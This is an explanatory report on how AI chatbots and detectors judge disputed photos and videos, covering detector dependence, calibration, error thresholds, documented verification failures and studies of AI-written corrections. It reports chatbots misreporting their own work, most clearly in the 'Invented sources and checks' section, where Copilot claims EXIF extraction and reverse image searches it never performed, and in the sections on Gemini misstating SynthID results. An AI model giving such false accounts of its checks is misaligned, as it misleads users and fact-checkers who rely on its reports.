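When several detectors flag the same picture, multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if they make their mistakes independently. Detectors that share training data or a design often fail on the same pictures, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

Two of the detectors in Ali's data build on the same pretrained image model, SigLIP2. On 2,000 fakes and 2,000 genuine photographs, a flag from one had a ratio of 5.1 and a flag from the other had a ratio of 14.4. Multiplying these gives 73, but Ali's counts imply that the true ratio when both flag a picture is about 42, so the second flag helps a great deal, but less than multiplication suggests. If the detectors' errors were independent, they would both have wrongly flagged about 18 of the same genuine photographs, but they both flagged 32 or 33. For the agency's photograph, multiplying would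 put the probability of a fake at 89% instead of the correct 82%.

Dependence between systems can be much worse when they agree that a picture is real. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested four general-purpose models from three companies on 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, along with 1,200 AI-made counterparts. None of the models rejected a genuine photograph, but 38.8% of the fakes fooled all four. If their errors had been independent, only 9.9% would have done so. A checker who starts at even odds and sees all four call the ship photograph real should therefore put the chance that it is fake at 28%, rather than the 9% that independence would imply.

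One reason detectors fail together is that they rely on the same clues. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes an ensemble of five detectors, three of which depended on fine pixel traces that compression removes, so one compressed upload could disable all three. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a similar overlap between text detectors. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that another detector from the same developer had missed, but only 4% of those the other detector had caught. Treating the two detectors' results as independent would have counted the same evidence twice.

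Chatbots create a less obvious kind of double counting because they read the caption as well as the image. GPT-5.6-sol rejected a post that placed two cricketers together at the 2026 final, questioning whether both had been there. When Yu and colleagues removed the caption, it accepted the same pictures. A checker who combined the first verdict with their own judgement that the caption was implausible would count the caption twice. Copied news reports cause the same problem, because ten sites that repeat one agency's story are still one source.

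Measuring how often a combination of results occurs among known fakes and among known genuine pictures, then using the ratio of those two rates, avoids double-counting related results. Where nobody has measured these rates, counting only the strongest result from each related group is safer than multiplying the ratios for all the individual results.

### A probability for each part of the claim

Calling the ship photograph and its caption "fake" could mean at least four things: that no camera took the picture, that someone altered its content, that it doesn't show the named port, or that it wasn't taken on the named day. A detector's flag is evidence only about the first two, and may not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. In NewsGuard's test, ScamAI flagged lightly retouched images more often than images whose meaning had been changed, so its flag was, if anything, slightly better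 evidence of harmless retouching than of a change in meaning.

Suppose the checker gives the four claims probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80% and 70%. Each is high, but if the claims were independent, the chance that all four are true would be only 48%. They probably aren't independent, because a picture recycled from an earlier disaster usually has both the wrong place and the wrong date. However the claims are related, the chance that all four are true lies between 35% and 70%. A reader given only a single figure also couldn't tell that the date, at 70%, is the least certain claim and the one to investigate next.

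*SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) describes a system in which a language model splits a post into as many as six claims and marks those that would change the post's meaning if they were false. One decisive contradiction of a marked claim is enough to refute the post, but confirming the post requires evidence for every marked claim. Ni's example is an aerial picture of the July 2018 floods in Mabi, Japan, with an invented caption that places it in "City A" in 2025. A report of flooding in City A matches the subject but does not connect this picture to the city. The Japanese mapping agency's record of the picture is enough to refute the caption.

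### Thresholds from the costs of error

A chatbot's answer should depend on both the probability that the image or video is genuine and how much harm each mistake would do. The table gives assumed values for the harm in a case where rejecting genuine material is twice as harmful as accepting fake material, and withholding a verdict does a little harm either way.

| Verdict | Cost if the picture is fake | Cost if the picture is genuine |
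|---|---|---|
| "Fake" | 0 | 10 |
| "Genuine" | 5 | 0 |
| "Not established" | 1 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the picture is fake, the expected loss is 10 × (1 − *p*) for "fake", 5 × *p* for "genuine" and 1 for "not established". The answer with the lowest expected loss is "fake" when *p* is above 90%, "genuine" when it is below 20%, and "not established" in between. The anonymous ship photograph, at 86%, is therefore "not established" despite the flag, and so is the agency's version, at 40%. With the weaker detector, *p* for the agency's version is 18%, so the right answer is "genuine" even though a detector has flagged it.

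If the chatbot had to choose between "fake" and "genuine", it would call a picture fake whenever the odds that it was fake exceeded 10 to 5, the ratio of the harm of calling a genuine picture fake to the harm of calling a fake one genuine. It would therefore call the anonymous photograph fake.

How serious each kind of error is depends on the dispute. Tan and colleagues cite reports that customers have sent retailers AI-altered pictures of damaged goods to get refunds, and a retailer might reasonably worry more about accepting fakes than about rejecting genuine photos. In a criminal trial, rejecting a genuine recording or accepting a forged one could each be disastrous. Ali points to Scots law, which requires a second, independent source for any crucial fact in a criminal case. For public disputes, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SynCred-Bench* that wrongly calling authentic images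 AI-made can harm journalists, institutions and ordinary people.

A strict threshold for calling pictures fake protects genuine ones, but it can cause a chatbot to miss many more fakes. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on AI-made documents and screenshots, such as false exam notices and receipts. The models caught 31.2% of the fakes on average, but only 10.5% when the researchers limited false alarms to 5% of genuine images. A strict threshold makes sense only if the chatbot does not treat pictures that fall below it as proven genuine.

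### The case for and against withholding a verdict

Fact-checking tasks for AI systems increasingly allow inconclusive verdicts. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) includes "not enough evidence" and "conflicting/cherry-picking" alongside "supported" and "refuted". In *MiniVer-V* (2026), which covers short videos, the system answers "insufficient" when it has checked all the available evidence and not found enough to decide. That answer depends on what the search found rather than on the model's confidence.

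Judging whether a claim is true separately from whether the evidence is sufficient to decide reduces errors. Ni trained one part of a system for each judgment. When the system answered 80% of test cases and withheld a verdict on the rest, 8.5% of its answers were wrong. When the 80% were chosen by the model's confidence alone, 13.8% were wrong. Sufficiency is partly a matter of opinion, though. Two human annotators who judged the same sets of evidence agreed 82% of the time.

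Withholding low-confidence verdicts can also backfire when the fakes are unfamiliar. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) tested a detector trained on images from one generator, Stable Diffusion, with images from another, Midjourney. Discarding low-confidence answers removed 52% of the detector's correct answers on the AI images but only 33% of its wrong ones, so the remaining answers on those images were less accurate than the full set.

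The more serious objection is that an inconclusive verdict can discredit genuine pictures. A politician who denies an authentic video can benefit from the liar's dividend just by saying that even the AI could not confirm it. Inconclusive verdicts are also a greater problem for anonymous witnesses, whose photographs have no credential, no named photographer and often no second source. In the study by Tan and colleagues, 136 people judged equal numbers of genuine and AI-made pictures, and 64% of their "unsure" answers were about genuine ones. The researchers see this as a sensible reluctance to reject real evidence, but it also meant that people often withheld belief from pictures that deserved it.

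The cost table can include this harm. Raising the cost of withholding a verdict on a genuine picture from 1 to 3 shrinks the range for "not established" from 20–90% to about 43–88%. A chatbot would then call the agency's photograph, at 40%, "genuine". But it would be wrong about two in five such pictures, and people would soon have good reason to ignore it.

When silence would do serious harm, a chatbot therefore has better reason to look for more evidence than to lower its standard for a verdict. Suppose the agency supplies the original file and neighbouring frames, and assume that such material is 20 times more likely to exist if the photograph is genuine. The probability of a fake then drops from 40% to 3%, and the chatbot can defend the picture without overstating anything. If Grok had found AFP's photographer, it would not have needed to withhold a verdict on the picture of Mariam Dawwas.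 A chatbot should answer "not established" only after a real search, and it should say what evidence is missing.

### Whether models know when they are unsure

These calculations need sound probabilities, and a chatbot's stated confidence is an unreliable source of them because it can be poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match how often the chatbot is right. Tan and colleagues let their four models answer "unsure", but the models did so only 9 times in 5,600. Higher confidence also went with lower accuracy. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but 29% of the time when it rated it 7. The models' strong tendency to answer "real" lowered these accuracy figures, since six in seven of the pictures were fake, but that does not justify how rarely they answered "unsure". People who judged the same kinds of pictures were right more often when they were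 more confident.

The models had useful information that their confidence ratings did not convey. When Tan and colleagues combined each verdict and its confidence into a single score, Gemini 3 Flash ranked a fake as more suspicious than a genuine photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people.

Newer models' confidence matches their accuracy more closely, at least on portraits. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 models on 66 real faces and 132 AI-made versions. Among the 14 models tested in June 2026, average confidence exceeded accuracy by as much as 29 percentage points. Of the other five, released by July, GPT-5.6-sol had a gap of only 0.1 points, and Claude-fable-5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

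The models' verdicts were not interchangeable, even though their average calibration was good. Claude-fable-5 caught every fake, so its verdict of "real" is close to conclusive for portraits like these. But it also flagged 22.7% of the real photographs, which gives its flag a likelihood ratio of only 4.4. GPT-5.6-sol caught 87% of the fakes and wrongly flagged one real face in 66, a ratio of about 57. If the disputed agency photograph were a portrait, a flag from Claude-fable-5 would raise the probability that it is fake from 10% to 33%, and a flag from GPT-5.6-sol would raise it to 86%. These ratios do not carry over to other pictures. GPT-5.6-sol's detection rate was less than half as high on the fakes collected by Yu and colleagues, although it was given different instructions in that test.

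The answers were also unstable. Kim and colleagues ran the test six times, starting with different labelled examples each time, and on average a model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the pictures. The models' explanations did little to help identify weak answers. None of the 3,738 explanations expressed uncertainty, and the models cited over-smooth skin both when they caught fakes and when they wrongly rejected real faces. A checker should not count such an explanation as further evidence beyond the verdict itself.

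Training may not easily fix this. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether a vision-language model's stated confidence depends on the reasoning it has just written. When the researchers varied that reasoning, the model's confidence in what it had seen barely changed in roughly 64–73% of cases. After training meant to improve calibration, the figure was 70–79%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) covers questions about images and text more generally. It supports an earlier finding that training models to reason makes them worse at withholding answers and that larger models are hardly better at this than smaller ones.

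Developers can instead calibrate a detector's scores on known examples, outside the conversation. The ensemble in *Fusion Under Component Failure* misjudged 106 of 2,000 images but gave high confidence scores to only seven of those errors. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a detector's calibrated probabilities were off by about one percentage point or less on average for familiar generators. Its performance fell by two to eight points on generator families absent from its training data, so developers have to repeat the measurements as new image tools appear.

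## Where chatbots go wrong on contested images

Most of the error rates above come from tests in which researchers gave a model a picture and a fixed instruction. A deployed chatbot may also search the web, read captions and use other tools, and each of these steps can introduce errors. Journalists and fact-checkers have documented many such errors.

### The Tow Center's test of 2025

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran an early systematic test, described in CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). Researchers gave ten press photographs of news events to seven chatbots: two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They asked the chatbots whether each picture was real and to identify its place, date and source. A fact-checker could have found these details fairly quickly with a reverse image search.

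Only 14 of the 280 answers, or 5%, gave the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5 did so just over a quarter of the time. If each chatbot answered 40 queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers and the other six gave about three in total.

The standard was strict. A chatbot failed if it named the wrong photographer, even if it got the place and date right, which would have been enough to settle most arguments about a picture. The mistakes about authenticity are more worrying. All ten photographs were genuine, yet every chatbot called at least one AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so with six. Sometimes a chatbot rejected a downloaded copy of a photograph but accepted a screenshot of it, or the reverse.

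Most of the chatbots went wrong partly because they searched the web using a written description of the picture instead of the picture itself, although GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a true reverse image search. One description can fit many photographs. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high mistook a house wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, since "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" described both. Grok noticed a European licence plate and southern European architecture in a picture of the 2024 floods in Valencia, but placed the flood in Venice because someone in the picture wore a shirt that read "Venice Beach".

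These models are now more than a year old. The test also could not show how often chatbots accept fakes, because it contained none.

### Full Fact's 39 errors

A trial by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has the opposite limitation, because most of the claims the charity investigates are false. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about a claim they were checking. They put it to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) before publishing the fact-check and again afterwards. They identified 39 major errors in the first five months.

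Full Fact counted a mistake once even if several models made it, so there were more wrong answers than mistakes counted. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after. The 33 earlier entries cover 60 wrong answers: 23 from Grok, 11 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten from Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine from ChatGPT and seven from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Of those 33 entries, 27 concern pictures or video. In 16 of them, at least one chatbot accepted something fake or fictional as real, such as an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane or a scene from an Egyptian television series. In another 10, chatbots misidentified the place, date or subject of genuine material. In the remaining one, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

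Publishing a fact-check often helped. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture as genuine gave the correct answer afterwards. But five of the six later errors were old ones that persisted. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire AI-generated, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. In the sixth, Grok stopped misquoting Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but denied that he was the mayor.

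These findings don't give an error rate, because Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked. Sixty wrong answers would be 12% of the total if each of the five models had answered 100 questions, but 3% if each had answered 400. Grok's place at the top of the list also means little unless all the models received the same questions.

Google objected that the trial used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. The objection about age applies better to the two 2.5 models than to 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact said was from Google's most recent generation. The retest is weak evidence of how Gemini handles breaking news, because Google ran it after Full Fact got in touch, when Gemini could probably find Full Fact's own articles on the claims.

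OpenAI also objected that the test used an API, the interface through which other software uses a model, which differs from the consumer version of ChatGPT, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The second objection is more serious, because a model that cannot open a link has to answer without seeing the picture. Some answers suggest that this happened. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan as "the back of a bus", and ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale. Such answers are weak evidence of how well a model judges pictures, but a chatbot that could not open the link should have said so.

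*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports failure rates for three chatbots tested by NewsGuard. Analysts made 20 videos with OpenAI's video generator Sora and removed the visible watermark with a free tool. They asked each chatbot "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about every video, which made 40 prompts per chatbot. Grok failed 38 of them, ChatGPT 37 and Gemini 31. Refusals counted as failures. The test included no genuine videos, so it could not measure how often the chatbots wrongly reject real footage.

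When the watermark was still visible, Gemini passed every time, ChatGPT failed on 7.5% of the prompts and Grok failed on 30%. The chatbots' success depended largely on the watermark. OpenAI acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT could not determine whether content was AI-generated, but ChatGPT told users this in only 2.5% of the tests.

### A Glasgow fire placed in Tel Aviv

On 5 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Musk encouraged X users to fact-check any post with Grok. Three days later, a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station, and a Turkish-language account posted video of it as "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that Grok first agreed that the video showed a building in Tel Aviv, and later said it was from a residential fire there in 2024. Full Fact's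 *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) matched the clip to a video of the Glasgow fire that the BBC had also used.

Grok's first answer repeated the caption. Its second correctly said the fire was unrelated to the war, but based this on matching the video to the wrong fire. In Full Fact's trial, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro also dated the video to October 2024. The three chatbots probably took the wrong year from a common source, such as a false post or one another's published answers.

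A false match can also discredit an image or video with a true caption, as it did with the photograph of Mariam Dawwas. After Israeli strikes on north-west Tehran, a genuine video showed fire running along drainage canals beside a boulevard. Grok identified it as the Skirball wildfire in Los Angeles in 2017. The Persian road signs were strong evidence against that, but Grok dismissed them as edited. Its answer did not change when users posted footage of the 2017 fire for comparison, or when X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told it to take account of a Community Note.

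### Genuine pictures called AI-made

Another user asked Grok whether a photograph of the Glasgow fire was real, and Grok repeatedly replied that AI had made it. The photograph was genuine. Full Fact traced the scene to a street near the station and matched its details to other images. Grok had also accepted a false caption on another genuine picture of the fire. It later apologised for misidentifying the video.

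In the Tow Center's test, GPT-5 wrongly labeled a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza as AI-generated. Its answer gave the reason that its search had found no copy in reputable news outlets, where such a striking scene would probably have appeared. This reasoning depends on a good search, and GPT-5's search had missed a widely published photograph.

People make the same accusation without using chatbots, as opposition accounts did over the photograph of the children's graves in Minab. Iranian authorities reported that the strike on the school there killed around 170 people, at least 110 of them schoolchildren (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

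Chatbots made other mistakes about the dead children. RTÉ cites a report by the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat that Grok misidentified genuine footage of the strike's aftermath as video from Kabul in 2021, while some X users were claiming that the strike had never happened. In Full Fact's trial, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real.

### Invented sources and checks

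Copilot produced the most elaborate fabrication in the Tow Center's test when researchers asked it about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar. It claimed to have extracted EXIF data from a screenshot that had none. It also claimed to have used three reverse image search engines, estimated the location from shadows and searched US copyright records. It concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025. A careful investigator might make many of these checks, so the answer could fool someone who knows what verification involves.

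Chatbots also cite more ordinary false sources, such as news outlets. ChatGPT attributed the Glasgow video to the Israeli outlet N12, with an exact date in October 2024 and a street in Tel Aviv. N12 may have shown a fire there, but the Glasgow fire happened more than a year later. In NewsGuard's test, Grok described a watermarked video about fighter jets for Iran as a report from "Sora News", which does not exist. The word "Sora" was evidence that AI had made the video, but Grok treated it as a broadcaster's name.

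### Gemini's reports of its own watermark check

A chatbot can also misreport the result of a real detection tool. Users of Gemini's SynthID check see only the chatbot's account of the result. In January 2026 Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong looking composed during her arrest. Less than an hour later the White House posted the same scene on X with Levy Armstrong in tears. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes three attempts to check the White House version.

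On the first attempt, the reporters uploaded the White House picture, a cropped copy of it and Noem's version. Gemini said SynthID indicated that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the first two. It added that Noem's seemed to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on this answer. Google then said it could not reproduce the result, so the reporters asked again. This time Gemini did not mention SynthID and called the White House picture "an authentic photograph". It also described Levy Armstrong as stoic, though she looked stoic only in Noem's version. Less than an hour later, on the third attempt, Gemini said SynthID showed the image was not made with Google's AI.

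The second answer was wrong, because the White House did not dispute that someone had doctored the picture. It is harder to say which of the others was wrong. Either the picture had a watermark that Gemini later failed to report, or it had none and the first answer was a false alarm. The public had no easy way to check for the watermark without Gemini, the reporters had not saved the exact wording of their first prompt, and Google never explained the discrepancy.

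In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories found a reproducible fault in Gemini. In *Warning*, Schenk, a co-founder of the site, describes opening four Gemini chats and uploading one AI-generated file and one genuine file to each, in turn. Two chats used images and two used videos, with the order reversed in each pair. After each upload, Schenk asked whether the file had a SynthID watermark.

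In all four chats, Gemini repeated its conclusion about the first file when asked about the second. It reported a watermark in genuine files and none in AI-generated ones, although the screen indicated each time that it was contacting a detection tool. Schenk suspected that the results were mixed up somewhere between the detector and Gemini's reply. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

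That fault does not obviously explain what happened to The Intercept, because Gemini's first answer there distinguished between files in the same chat. But both cases are reasons to check a detector's result directly, which Google's public SynthID portal now allows. A chatbot that runs such a check could show the tool's output beside its own interpretation, so that users can spot a mismatch.

### What the tests of autumn 2026 change

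Newer models seem much less prone to call genuine photographs AI-made. Of the eight general-purpose models that Yu and colleagues tested without web search, six wrongly flagged fewer than 6% of the genuine photographs, and the other two flagged 12% and 17%. But the eight caught only 37–62% of the fakes. American adults did about as well at spotting fakes in Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, though with a different set of pictures.

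The models still relied heavily on the clues surrounding a picture. Cropping the original posts of 12 fakes removed both the text of the claim and a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and the models' average detection rate on these fakes fell by 45 percentage points.

Web search mainly improves the reasons a model gives. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,527 images, with and without tools for searching the web, finding similar images and reading pages. Fact-checking websites were blocked, so the models worked much as they would before anyone had published a debunking. An image counted as "supported" if the situation it showed was factual, even if AI had made the picture, and as "refuted" if the situation was not factual.

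| Model | Search tools | Supported images accepted | Refuted images rejected | Right verdict with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 80% | 72% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 84% | 72% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | No | 72% | 80% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Yes | 84% | 79% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 29% | 97% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 30% | 95% | 33% |

Search hardly improved GPT-5.5's verdicts, but the share of its correct verdicts that rested on sufficient evidence rose from about 5% to about 67%. In a dispute, a correct verdict without evidence gives a doubtful reader no reason to accept it. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded all the answers, including its own, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

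Gemini 3.1 Pro still rejected too many images when it could use search tools, including about 70% of the supported ones. Some of the supported images were AI-generated pictures of true situations, so this figure is not its rejection rate for genuine photographs. It is still a serious fault in a chatbot that people ask whether something happened.

Chatbots struggle with manipulated video even when they can search online. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 222 manipulated videos and let them search for related footage. GPT-5.5 did best, but it identified everything false in only 43% of the videos. It found most of the falsehoods when editors had combined footage from several sources, but at most 17% of them in any category of AI-generated manipulation. The researchers chose videos that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could not expose from the footage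 alone, so ordinary fakes should be easier. Some models also stopped searching before they had explained the whole manipulation.

Chatbots' performance on written claims is a poor guide to their performance on images. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were better than search engines at not repeating them uncritically. Results were more mixed in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, for which the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 everyday civic questions in text every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some were out of date, and one model abandoned a previously coherent answer.

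Chatbots also still disagree about the same picture. Grok called the altered photograph from the White House dinner for Xi Jinping authentic in September 2026, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Copilot cited insufficient evidence, according to International Business Times UK. None of the three research tests included Grok, so they do not show whether it has improved. They also left out the newest flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

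## Whether a correction works better from an AI or from a person

A chatbot that has reached the right verdict on a picture still has to convince someone, and it may do so better or worse than a person would. Researchers have tested this in three ways. Some studies keep the words of a correction the same and change only whether readers are told that an AI or a person wrote it. Others compare corrections that an AI wrote with corrections that people wrote. A few have a live AI and a live person talk with similar audiences. An AI label could make a correction less persuasive even if AI writes more persuasive corrections than people do, so a result from one kind of test doesn't settle the others. Almost all of this work concerns written claims, beliefs and opinions, not pictures.

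### The same words under different labels

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts would reject. Participants rated their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100 before and after a two-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which tried to talk them out of it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor a more human writing style made a significant difference.

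The label "expert" was ambiguous, since an expert need not be a person. When asked afterwards, 45% of the people in the "expert" group used words showing they thought they had talked to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the "expert" group than the AI group (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed everyone who left had kept their belief.

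Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model accounts for the data than another. It favoured a model without any effects of label or style by about 518,000 to 1. That figure overstates the evidence that the label has no effect, because the simpler model leaves out six effects at once. If each contributed equally, the factor for each would be about 9 to 1.

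In an interview for *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin said that a person with the same knowledge could probably have changed beliefs by a similar amount. However, a person would find it difficult to assemble that much information during a conversation. Boissin also cautioned that source labels might still matter in other settings.

A later experiment with nearly the same method found that the chatbot was more persuasive when participants thought it was a person. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited British and American adults with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. Participants debated a conspiracy theory about the disease for three rounds with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew that they were talking to an AI, while others believed that their partner was a communication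 student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers supported this story with typing delays and occasional spelling mistakes. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points under the AI label and 13 points under the human ones. The researchers had predicted a larger drop under the AI label, on the theory that people feel less judged by a machine, but participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI.

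The gap may be smaller than it looks. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a person, but they made no matching exclusion under the AI label. If the groups in the final sample of 554 were about equal in size, those 87 made up nearly a third of the people who received a human label. If none of them had changed their minds, the average drop under the human label would have been about 9 points, only slightly more than under the AI label. The style of the replies may also have mattered. In both groups, a second copy of the model rewrote each reply to sound human, which made it less polite, and people may accept bluntness more readily from a journalist than from a chatbot.

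Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from the earlier one. Health beliefs are more personal than beliefs about, for example, the Kennedy assassination, so people may pay closer attention to who is correcting them. Public attitudes to chatbots may also have become more negative between the two experiments. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

*Artificial Influence?*, a 2025 experiment by Goel and colleagues, suggests that the choice of human label matters too. In it, 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief talked to ChatGPT-4o, which the researchers presented as ChatGPT, an expert on the topic or a fellow survey respondent who disagreed. Across the labels, 29% of participants switched to the accurate version of the belief. The expert label reduced certainty significantly more than the fellow-respondent label did, but the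 ChatGPT label did not differ significantly from the fellow-respondent label in that direction. The study compared each label only with the fellow-respondent label, so it does not show that the expert label works better than the ChatGPT label.

In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (2025), Goel concludes that ChatGPT persuades through what it writes, not through any special credibility as a source. The other two experiments are consistent with this, since none of the three found that telling people they were talking to an AI made a correction more effective. The reduction in the correction's effect ranged from none to nearly half.

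Whether a correction is labelled as coming from an AI or a person may matter more when its argument is weak. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026, *Label Over Logic?*) had 505 people rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy such as a false dilemma. Everyone saw comments from the same pool, but the stated author varied. On a five-point scale, the flawed comments averaged 3.35 when readers thought a human had written them, 2.53 when they thought an AI had, and 2.40 when they were told nothing about the author. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. People seem to forgive bad reasoning more readily in a human than in an AI, while a well-argued correction may lose little by carrying an AI label. However, the participants were judging logic, and nobody was trying to change their beliefs.

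### Labels with political associations

On X, readers see the chatbot's name, which may carry political associations. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied how people use and respond to fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity. The latest version of the paper counts 1,671,841 fact-check requests. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

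The paper also includes a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made their beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. This comparison is indirect, because those studies used other claims and other participants. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

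*@Grok Is This True?* reports that when Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the post true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its developer interface did about as well as the humans. A reader who prefers one chatbot for political reasons will therefore sometimes get a different verdict than the other would have given.

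Perceived bias can weaken a correction even when the same model gives it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ran an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, some read a warning that its training data favoured the opposing party's sources. The strongest warning added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who saw the strongest one. The latter group also argued more with the chatbot instead of ignoring it. Perceived bias may help explain the split over Grok, whose owner is a prominent political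 figure, although even the strongest warning left most of the correction's effect intact.

Human fact-checkers have political reputations too, which gives AI an advantage with some audiences. In an experiment at the London School of Economics, Hegemann (2025), *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated social media feed. Fictional posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Some posts carried a fact-checking label from an AI, Community Notes or independent fact-checkers, and others carried none. Taken together, the labels reduced engagement with false posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. AI labels worked best and reliably outperformed those from independent fact-checkers, which had no dependable effect.

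Engagement here meant reacting to, reposting or commenting on a post, which does not show what anyone believed. People may stop commenting on a false post they still believe, or comment on one to object to it. The effect was also small. Hegemann notes that an experiment published in 2020 found that AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information, and suggests that Republicans may now see AI as less biased than human fact-checkers. If so, an AI label can do worse than a stranger with no evident agenda, as in Ballot's experiment, but still do better than an institution the audience distrusts.

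### Corrections that AI and people wrote

AI corrections also differ from human ones in content and accuracy. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment on this, in which the AI's fact-checks performed poorly. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by people, and others saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. One set of participants said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Discernment was the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones.

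Human fact-checks raised this measure by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve it, and the estimate was slightly negative. The model correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. It called four true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. Its fact-checks lowered belief in the true headlines it called false by about 13 points and raised belief in the false headlines it was unsure about by about 9.

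The human fact-checks helped mostly by confirming true headlines, raising belief in them by nearly 16 points. A chatbot that exposes fakes well but cannot confirm that real photographs are genuine would repeat ChatGPT 3.5's failure.

The groups in the experiment read information that differed in author and accuracy, and only the participants who saw ChatGPT's fact-checks learned where their information came from. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people ignore an AI's corrections because an AI wrote them. The model tested is also several generations old now, and it often replied that it had no information on whether an event had happened. Current chatbots can search for that information.

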